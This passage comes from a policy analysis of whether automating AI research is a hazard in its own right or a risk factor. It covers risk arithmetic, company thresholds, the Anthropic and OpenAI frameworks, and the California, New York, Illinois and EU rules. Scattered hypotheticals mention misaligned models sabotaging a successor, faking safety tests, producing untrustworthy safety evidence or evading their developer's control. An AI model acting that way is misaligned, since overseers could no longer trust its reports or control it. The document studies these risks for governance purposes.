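| 5 | 15% | 17.1% |

Total risk still falls if hurrying doubles the transition risk, but rises if hurrying triples it. Total risk stays the same if hurrying raises the transition risk to about 11.9%.

A yearly risk of 0.5% probably overstates the benefit of speed, because it would add up to a 39% chance of catastrophe over a century. Ord estimates existential risk over the century at one in six overall and one in ten from AI, which leaves about 7 percentage points for everything else, or roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate, cutting the wait from 20 years to 5 reduces total risk only if it raises the transition risk by less than about one percentage point, to below about 6%. Even the lower rate overstates the benefit of speed, because some of the 7 points come from technologies that don't exist yet.

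The example also assumes that advanced AI ends the state risk. If countries still had nuclear weapons aimed at each other afterwards, the yearly risk would continue, and developing advanced AI sooner would not reduce anyone's exposure to it.

### When speed changes only the date

Faster AI research might not change the total risk. The economist Charles Jones has modelled technological development as Russian roulette, in which each new technology carries some chance of catastrophe. In this model, faster research would bring a catastrophe forward, but wouldn't make one more likely unless it led people to develop more technologies in total.

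*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) works out when faster research changes the total risk and when it only moves that risk earlier. If research goes ten times as fast, each step takes a tenth of the time. If the danger per month also rises tenfold, the total risk of the transition stays the same but comes earlier. That total roughly doubles if the danger per month rises twentyfold, and roughly halves if it rises only fivefold.

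Ord gives a good reason to expect danger to rise more than in proportion to the speed of research. If each new model is a much bigger leap than the last, there won't be models of intermediate ability whose harms society can learn from. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that one safety measure can sometimes cover many experiments. A city that monitors its waste water for new diseases can catch an outbreak from any of ten laboratories, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Similarly, an AI company might use one system to monitor thousands of agents, but it has to test each new model separately. Once it builds models faster than it can test them properly, danger probably rises more than in proportion to speed.

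Ord's estimates cover a single century, so if automation only moved an AI transition from 2130 to 2040, it would raise the risk for this century without changing the long-run risk. Whether AI research automation is a risk factor would then depend on whether one counts only catastrophes before 2100 or all catastrophes.

If a transition has a 5% chance of killing everyone, having it ten years earlier would also shorten the lives of people alive today who would have lived through that decade, by an average of six months. But they would get any medical benefits of advanced AI ten years sooner.

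### The economic case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological growth usually lowers existential risk in the long run, or at least doesn't raise it. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again. If the world kept being set back this way, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually. Stopping all progress today would similarly leave the world stuck with the dangerous technologies it already has.

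Growth also makes people richer, and richer societies will give up more for safety. Risk might therefore rise and then fall as a society develops, as economists have argued pollution does. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the yearly risk is 0.1% and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

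But these results assume that all technology accelerates at once, including vaccines and other defences, whereas AI research automation speeds up one field first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample that fits this case better, in which new technology makes the world more dangerous while safety improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows roughly with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely in their model. If it grows roughly with time to the power of 1.5, the chance falls to zero.

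Real governments would fall somewhere between a fixed schedule and the ideal response that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume elsewhere. They could spend some of the wealth from AI on safety, but they would still need years to pass laws and build vaccine plants. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if there were a severe and lasting policy failure. It might count as such a failure if governments couldn't keep up with a decade of AI progress every year.

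AI might also make the decisions instead of governments. Growiec and Prettner consider an economy run this way in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). If the AI's values became fixed before anyone realised that further growth was dangerous, it might underestimate the risk and fail to protect people. Growing richer wouldn't help if nobody could change those values.

### When automation makes AI safer

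Automated researchers have already had some success with safety problems, so AI research automation could be partly a security factor. Whether this is enough to offset the danger depends on how much safety work still needs people.

Suppose that, at today's pace, a company needs ten years to build an AI system and ten years to learn how to make it safe. Automation then makes this research ten times as fast, except for two years of safety work that consist of discussions and judgements AI can't speed up. The system is ready after one year. The safety work takes 2.8 years, 0.8 for the automated part and two for the rest, so it finishes 1.8 years after the system is ready. Assigning more automated researchers to safety could shorten only the 0.8 years, so the safety work would still finish at least a year late.

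If the company waits for the safety work, it can deploy a safe AI after 2.8 years instead of ten. The transition is then as safe as it would have been without automation, and the world spends 7.2 fewer years exposed to state risks, so AI research automation lowers the total risk. If the company deploys the AI after one year, the world avoids a little more state risk but goes through the transition with much of the safety work unfinished. With the background risk implied by Ord's estimates, the added transition risk would almost certainly outweigh the state risk avoided.

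Companies may not want to wait if a rival is close behind. Ord expects AI systems that improve AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Among the processes that reduce risk, he mentions safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond to what is happening. AI might help with some of this work, but it can't do much to speed up the decisions of a board of directors or a parliament.

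Automated safety research also has to be correct, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that people may miss its mistakes. If the AI doing the research is misaligned, a company could have ten times as much evidence that its next model is safe but no good reason to trust that evidence. This could be worse than having little evidence, because the company might deploy a model it would otherwise have held back.

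### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would show how much automation speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. A developer could give the same automated researchers equal compute for each and measure their progress. The comparison would have to count the time people spend checking the results and include problems without a clear score, since automation works best on problems that have one. If safety research sped up at least as much as capabilities research, the argument that automation raises total risk would be much weaker.

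Accident records could show whether speed adds danger or only brings it forward. Suppose a company starts releasing models twice as often, with the same improvement from each model to the next. If the number of serious incidents per model stays the same, the number per year will double, but only because the incidents happen sooner. If the number per model rises, speed is adding danger. This evidence would be imperfect, because a safety team that prevents small accidents might still miss a fault that could cause a catastrophe.

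Better estimates of r would help us judge the size of the effect more than its direction. If r is well below 1, automation can still speed up research, but the acceleration will fade, and automation will probably do less good and less harm. In Tadepalli's model, learning how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating. But Ord cautions that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the returns to research could change later.

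The answer also depends on the yearly risk from everything else, which can't be measured because there have been too few catastrophes. Someone who puts that risk at 0.5% has a much better reason to hurry than someone who puts it at 0.07%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, AI research automation probably raises total risk when companies deploy each model as soon as it is ready, and could lower it when they wait for the safety work to catch up. Researchers can't determine by measurement which will happen, because that depends on what companies and governments decide.

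## What thresholds each classification would set

If AI research automation is a hazard, it needs its own threshold for when companies and governments should act, set where the harm it could cause becomes intolerable. If it is a risk factor, the relevant thresholds are those for pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control, and faster research should change the level at which those are set or how often developers check them.

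### Expected harm

The usual way to set a threshold for a hazard is to estimate its expected harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues look for minimum thresholds that all frontier developers could share. For each pathway, meaning each way in which someone could use a model to do harm, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × harm from a success

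They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the differences across all pathways. As an invented example, suppose criminals try to extort companies 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million a year through this pathway. A regulator could forbid releases that add more than a set amount of expected harm across all pathways.

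Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, less than 1 for a model restricted to vetted customers or the developer's own staff, and potentially more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. This makes sense for cyberattack, since a hacking model is less dangerous if few people can reach it, but much less sense for AI research automation, most of which happens inside the company.

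For cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculate that public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, a damage figure in both California's and New York's AI laws, although California's law counts the damage from a single incident rather than a year's total. Many of the inputs are their own guesses, and the $500 billion could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $100 billion, the added harm would be nearly $14 billion, so the conclusion that it exceeds $1 billion is much more certain than the $68 billion figure. The calculation leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, but Anterola and colleagues find that about $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from routine crime such as phishing.

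They also propose a simple test that auditors could use, in which a model crosses the cyber floor if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in six of ten. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, judged that GPT-5.5 had reached it, and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview didn't trigger anything under the company's policy, even though it completed the attack more often than GPT-5.5.

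A floor is harder to set for biology. Investigators have decades of records of computer break-ins, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts have to guess how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each stage and can't check their guesses against real attacks. The available tests mostly cover the early stages, such as planning, where models already score near the maximum. Anthropic's trials, which come closest to covering the whole process, measured how much a model improved people's written plans. The improvement rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold improvement that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but the trials were so small that all of these differences could be chance. Anterola and colleagues therefore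 describe the evidence that a biological floor would need, but don't set one.

### Why the formula fails for AI research

Anterola and colleagues consider this kind of modelling "not currently feasible" for AI research automation. It isn't clear what the terms in the formula would mean, since a company might fully automate its research only once, so there is no yearly number of attempts. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that it would go badly, and the harm could be anything from zero to human extinction.

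The problem remains even if an analyst leaves out the direct routes. To estimate how many deaths automation would cause through pandemics, the analyst would need the biological figures that don't exist yet and would have to avoid counting those deaths again under biology.

This is a practical difficulty for supporters of the hazard view, who want automation to have its own threshold but can't derive one from a calculation of harm, as they would for cyberattack. Any number they choose will rest on judgement about what level of automation is too much. The danger could still be large, since a lack of data also prevents anyone from setting a biological floor, even though pandemics are clearly dangerous.

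### What the companies have written

The three companies that Anterola and colleagues compare have all written thresholds for AI research. Each uses one kind based on what AI can do and another, a rate-of-progress threshold, based on how fast AI is improving.

| Company | What AI can do | How fast AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation |
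| OpenAI | High: help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: work as a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

Thresholds based on a model's ability to do AI research better suit the view that automation is a hazard in its own right, because people could lose track of the research, or a model could sabotage its successor, even if AI improved no faster than before. If automation is instead a factor that raises other risks, thresholds based on the speed of AI progress fit better. Governments and companies have less time to prepare for a dangerous model if it arrives sooner, whether people or AI did the research.

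Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for both classifications. Anthropic worries that automated AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly, which is the amplifier argument. But the threshold officially covers automated research in any field where fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. This concern resembles the strongest candidate for a direct hazard, in which one company or state gets too far ahead. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

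The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic counts the speed trigger as met if it observes or expects AI to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

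"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress improves AI as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would. Doubling the rate would then match an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly calculates how much harder. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra chips for experiments, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure is now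 nearer ten, because ideas get harder to find as research goes on. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a regulator who set the threshold at double researchers' productivity would act far earlier than one who used Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic has had trouble settling on the wording. In February 2026, the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers weren't sure whether this meant the progress of AI or the output of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the progress of AI. In July, it added the comparison with the fastest past rate and raised the standard for the last condition, which had required only that the trend "could" lead to more acceleration. In the list of changes, Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

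The July change makes the speed trigger less useful on the hazard view. Anthropic wouldn't count the trigger as met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose new chips stopped arriving and automated researchers made up exactly for the loss. AI might be doing nearly all the research, and staff might understand very little of it, but the overall rate of progress wouldn't have changed. Anthropic's other trigger would apply only once AI could replace the entire research staff.

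### Which thresholds have companies crossed?

Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold, after getting close for most of the year. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the threshold, but found it "increasingly difficult" to be confident of this. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report.

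*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on November 9, Anthropic published a safety report judging, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expectation, which is sensible because test scores can show that research has sped up only after that research has happened.

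Cotra thinks Anthropic's past progress shows that it had already crossed the threshold. She relies on METR's October assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. Reasonable choices of method can therefore put the same company above or below a threshold of two.

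The other two companies have reported less. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6, a model from earlier in 2026, below its High level and therefore below Critical. Google DeepMind found in October that AI was automating some parts of its research but not significantly accelerating the whole, which suggests that it had not reached either of its levels.

The companies measure different things against different baselines, and Anthropic based its determination partly on forecasts, so the determination does not show that Anthropic has automated far more of its research than its rivals have. OpenAI might also meet Anthropic's threshold, or Anthropic might fall short of OpenAI's.

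### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues want to make such comparisons possible. They can't calculate expected harm for automated research, so they look for the minimum that all three companies have already accepted. They propose setting it at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

The figure of five comes from OpenAI's Critical level, where a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the usual time. Anthropic's figure is two, but both thresholds amount to a gain of one extra year of progress. Anthropic expects the doubling to last a year, which would produce two years of progress, while three months at five times the normal speed would produce 15 months of progress. Anterola and colleagues treat OpenAI's "several months" as three to get this match. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with almost any number, because the company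 doesn't define "substantially".

To measure progress, they suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The speed-up is then

speed-up = (points gained since an earlier model ÷ years between the two models) ÷ baseline points per year

The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If a regulator compared each year only with the one before, a company could double its research speed every year and be eight times as fast after three years without ever exceeding a factor of two.

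Anterola and colleagues tried the method on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. For the baseline, they took the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138. That is about 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161. The model before it, Opus 4.6, was only two months older, so they went back to Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and come out 134 days before Mythos Preview. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is about 43.6 points a year:

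43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.66

Mythos Preview was therefore well below the floor, which it would have needed a score of about 175 to reach. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead, and ignoring the three-month rule, gives a speed-up of 3.29, which is still too low.

The same example shows that the floor and Anthropic's threshold are less alike than the matching gains suggest. If Anthropic improved its models at 2.66 times the baseline rate, it would gain an extra year of progress in a little over seven months, enough to double its rate for the year as a whole. But it could continue at that speed indefinitely without crossing the floor. By November, Anthropic had declared its own threshold met while METR's estimate of its speed was still around two. All three companies could probably accept the floor, partly because it requires so little of them. A regulator who relied on the floor alone would have had no reason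 to act in 2026.

The floor also relies on evidence about past research. The research that produced Mythos Preview took place before the model existed, so its score doesn't reflect how much the model itself speeds up research. That effect appears only in the models it helps to build. Using release dates adds to the delay, since a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. A company could also postpone a release to stay below the floor, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that auditors may need to check when a model first became available inside the company.

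A high score also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with much more computing power than its predecessors, in which case some of the jump would not be due to automation. Auditors could look for a sudden increase in computing power, or check whether models are also getting better at AI research itself. But Anterola and colleagues argue that the cause may not matter much, because faster progress makes other risks worse wherever it comes from. This argument fits the amplifier view, but it doesn't address fears of sabotage or a loss of understanding, because those dangers come from AI doing the work and would not grow if a company got faster by buying more chips.

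The result also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic uses a different selection from Epoch's, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Developers will need to add harder tests as models master the old ones, and the new tests could change the slope. Newer models may also make better use of extra computing power during a test, so the amount testers allow can affect the apparent rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues cite earlier work in which the slope of the index changed little with different selections of tests, though this is less reassuring about future tests than about existing ones.

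### Moving the other thresholds instead

If AI research automation is a risk factor, a regulator can measure its speed and adjust the thresholds for other hazards to match, without having to find the exact speed at which it becomes intolerable.

Suppose models become dangerous at hacking when they reach a certain score on the index, and a developer tests its models every six months. A model that is safe on the day of the test may be replaced by a dangerous one before the next test. To prevent this, the developer has to add safeguards early, while its models are still some distance below the dangerous score. That distance is the safety margin:

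safety margin = rate of progress × time between tests

The margin for six-monthly tests is about 8 points at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year and about 22 points at the Mythos Preview rate of 43.6. At the Mythos Preview rate, the developer could instead keep the 8-point margin by testing about every 2.3 months.

If the dangerous score were 161, the score of Mythos Preview, an 8-point margin would trigger safeguards at 153, just above Opus 4.6's score. A 22-point margin would trigger them at 139, just above the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than a year before Mythos Preview. With the wider margin, customers would have faced restrictions on several models that weren't dangerous. More frequent tests avoid this problem, but they take more staff time, and a hurried test may miss something.

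Testing more often also can't make up for safeguards that take a long time to build. If the developer needs three months after a worrying test to get safeguards working, the margin has to cover nine months of progress instead of six. That is about 12 points at the baseline rate and 33 at the Mythos Preview rate. To keep the 12-point margin at the faster rate, the developer would have to test roughly every 12 days. At three times the baseline rate, progress would use up the 12 points within three months, and no testing schedule would be enough. The developer would then need a wider margin, quicker safeguards or slower research.

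This is a good argument against waiting for the common floor. At five times the baseline rate, models would use up the original 8-point margin in about five weeks. A developer that changed its testing schedule only after three months at that speed would have had no margin left for most of that time.

Anthropic has already used a rule that adjusts itself like this. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, it planned a full round of tests whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after the main training run. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the fourfold condition would be met about every seven and a half months. If progress became twice as fast, that interval would halve without a change to the policy. But in the same revision, Anthropic dropped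 a fixed safety margin because it thought the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how wide the margin should be.

A single index is also a poor measure of particular dangers. A model could gain 16 points by getting better at mathematics and programming while learning little about viruses, so a developer would need a separate rate for each hazard. The method can only move thresholds that exist, so it can't yet do much for biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a common floor. It also doesn't address a company that uses an obedient AI to seize power, or a government that attacks its rival's data centres, because no safety framework has a score at which either becomes likely. Those dangers are a good reason to keep a threshold for automation itself, even for someone who thinks most of the risk comes through other hazards.

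Anthropic seems to be moving towards using both. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research separately from safeguards for individual models.

### Can a red line capture the risk?

Bodkin and colleagues write that researchers surveyed by Field and colleagues doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line around automated AI research. One researcher worried that making a line more concrete would separate it from the danger it was meant to capture.

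A government could forbid any company from letting AI lead more than half of its research tasks (Anthropic's figure is 26%). That rule would be concrete, but a company could pass 50% with little effect if people still did the few tasks that limit the overall pace, or it could stay below 50% by dividing the human work into more tasks. A rule against "starting an intelligence explosion" would target the right thing, but nobody could tell when a company had broken it. These problems may explain why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a threshold on its automation measures at which it would limit the research, a gap that Bodkin and colleagues point out.

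The interviews took place before anyone had much experience with thresholds of this kind. Anthropic's experience since then mostly supports the sceptics. The company rewrote its threshold twice in five months to express what it meant more accurately, and the current version relies on several judgements about what is plausible or likely.

Still, a threshold can be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins. Driving doesn't start being dangerous at 30 miles an hour, but a speed limit of 30 saves lives. How precise a threshold needs to be depends on what follows from crossing it. If a developer only has to test its models more often, a slightly misplaced threshold wastes some money or slightly reduces the margin of safety. If the developer has to stop its research, a threshold set too low could delay medical cures and safety work for nothing, and one set too high could be crossed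 only after the last chance to act. The researchers' doubts are therefore a bigger problem for the hazard view, which is more likely to call for a halt.

Supporters of the hazard view could instead choose a threshold that doesn't depend on speed. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research can explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. This test targets the danger that people will lose track of the research, and it could reveal the problem while AI was still improving at its normal rate. But it wouldn't stop a company whose staff understood their research and used it to seize power.

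## What duties each classification would impose

A threshold settles when a company or government has to act. What they then have to do depends more on the classification.

If AI research automation is classified as a hazard in its own right, the duties would apply to the research itself. A company might need a regulator's approval before it lets AI agents run whole research projects. It might have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator could also limit how much computing power the agents use, or order the company to stop.

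If AI research automation is classified as a risk factor, most of the duties concern the risks it raises, and the research itself continues. The company reports how fast its research is going, tests its models more often, and strengthens its safeguards against biological and cyber misuse sooner than it had planned. The government prepares society for whatever the research produces, for example by building vaccine plants.

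Choosing the wrong set of duties does harm in either case. If a government requires approval for research that only amplifies other risks, it may delay medical cures to reduce risks that better DNA screening would have reduced as much, and more cheaply. If it only collects reports and automation turns out to be a hazard in its own right, officials may not learn that a model sabotaged its successor until months after anyone could have stopped it.

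### What American state laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does one of three things:

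- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

AI research automation isn't on the list, so it matters under this law only if it contributes to something listed, which in effect makes it a risk factor.

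Using AI to speed up research might "materially contribute" to a catastrophe under the definition. Suppose a company puts an AI model in charge of its research, and its next model can help design a virus a year earlier than anyone expected. A terrorist uses the new model to kill 200 people. The company's development of the new model very probably counts as a contribution, and its use of the older model might too. The definition mentions the use of "a frontier model" and then an incident involving "a frontier model", but doesn't require them to be the same model, so on a literal reading, using one model to build another could contribute to the attack. However, the law doesn't define "materially contribute", and the company could argue that the deaths depended on many later decisions, such as releasing the new model with weak safeguards.

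The phrase "a single incident" excludes much of an amplifier's effect. Suppose faster research increases the number of cyberattacks from 10 a year to 40, and each causes $100 million in damage. Yearly damage rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, but no single attack comes close to the law's threshold.

The law also doesn't cover the best candidate for a direct route to catastrophe. If a company used an obedient AI to seize power, the model wouldn't have evaded anyone's control, and people would be overseeing what it did. A frightened government could fire missiles at a rival's data centre without any frontier model having done anything on the law's list. SB 53 would do almost nothing to address the concerns of someone who holds the hazard view because of these dangers.

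New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same structure. The bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

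The three laws differ more in how they check on companies. The Illinois entries below come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the governor's signature.

| Duty of large developers | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
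| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| Register with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

These are the duties one would expect for a risk factor. None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before it automates its research.

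One duty comes close to treating research automation as a hazard in its own right. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. This could cover an AI agent that faked a safety test on its successor, but not if it did so in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

### Companies write part of the law themselves

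Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer's own classification has some legal force. If a developer promises in its framework to stop research at a certain level of automation, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer continues. If the framework mentions automation only as one possible cause of loss of control, the developer has to do only what it has promised to do about loss of control.

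OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives self-improvement its own category, but the separate document OpenAI wrote for Californian and European law does not. A state might therefore be unable to enforce the framework, which is the stricter of the two.

The penalties are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, another law firm's summary, explains that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty.

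A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold twice in five months for what seem to be good reasons. A company with worse reasons could use the same procedure to drop a commitment just before it had to meet it.

### A source of risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI uses the same four in its document for regulators,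 and AI research automation isn't among them.

The code separately covers sources of systemic risk. A comparison of safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists model capabilities among these sources. The ability to do AI research is a capability, so it fits naturally in this category, which is very close to that of risk factors.

A company that signs the code therefore has to work out how automating its research affects the four risks, but it doesn't have to show that the automation is acceptable in itself. Several duties in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* suit that task. Signatories assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can set by time, computing power or what a model has access to, so a company could run one whenever it gave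 its research agents a new tool. Finally, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk any of their models has reached. If automation doubles the speed of research, the company should move those dates earlier.

The chapter goes a little further than the American laws by requiring a signatory to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and, if they are not, to add safeguards and assess the risks again. This resembles a safety case, except that the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

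### Rules designed for products

All of these laws work best when a company finishes a model and then releases it, but most AI research automation happens before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the rules in California, New York and the EU and a proposed federal law, and finds gaps in how all four apply to models that never leave the company.

It is often unclear whether the rules apply. California and New York expect developers to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word, which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption wouldn't cover a company using AI to speed up its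 commercial model development.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest of the four to treating advanced AI as a hazard, because it would forbid companies to deploy a model that didn't meet its requirements. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could run a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban.

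Companies also change their internal models constantly. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. Quarterly summaries help less as research speeds up. A company's models gain about 4 points on the capabilities index between summaries at the baseline rate of progress used for the common floor, and about 11 at the rate measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

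Finally, regulators have no independent way to monitor internal models. Customers and outside researchers notice when a public model misbehaves, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. The states receive summaries without the underlying test results. European regulators get detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model they mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

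These gaps are easier to fix if automation is classified as a risk factor. A state could define "extensively" and require monthly figures and the underlying data. Illinois has already partly addressed the gaps by letting auditors see unredacted documents. But the auditors will mainly check whether a company did what it promised, so a company that made weak promises can still comply fully.

Prior approval is harder to arrange because the regulator must choose which event requires it. A regulator that reviewed one change at a time and took 30 days over each could approve 12 a year, while the company might make that many in two weeks. Approval would have to apply to something rarer, such as the first time a company lets agents start large training runs without asking a person. If the regulator chose the wrong event, people could lose track of the research even if the company broke no rules.

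### Strict rules for a risk factor

Google DeepMind calls the ability to do AI research a risk factor, but applies its strictest rules to that ability. The company recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

| What the model can do | Recommended security | Review of safeguards before internal use |
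|---|---|---|
| Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Level 2+ | Not required |
| Help with a high-impact cyberattack | Level 2+ | Not required |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | Level 2+ | Not required |
| Substantially accelerate AI research | Level 3 | Required if the use is high-risk |
| Do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams | Level 4 | Required if the use is high-risk |

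A model that can help someone make a pathogen gets less protection than one that writes good research code, partly because of who would want to steal each one. Google DeepMind thinks a biological model would most help people with low to medium resources, who probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft. A model that can do AI research would attract much more capable thieves, and could give them several dangerous abilities instead of one. The higher security levels therefore follow from the amplifier view, since it is worth spending more to protect a model that could make more hazards worse if stolen.

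A model that knows about viruses is dangerous mainly in the hands of an outsider, so Google DeepMind relies on background checks and access restrictions to manage the risk from its own staff. A misaligned research model could do harm even if it were only used inside the company, so the company's governance body has to accept a safety case before any high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of the research levels. One would expect safety cases and prior approval for a hazard in its own right.

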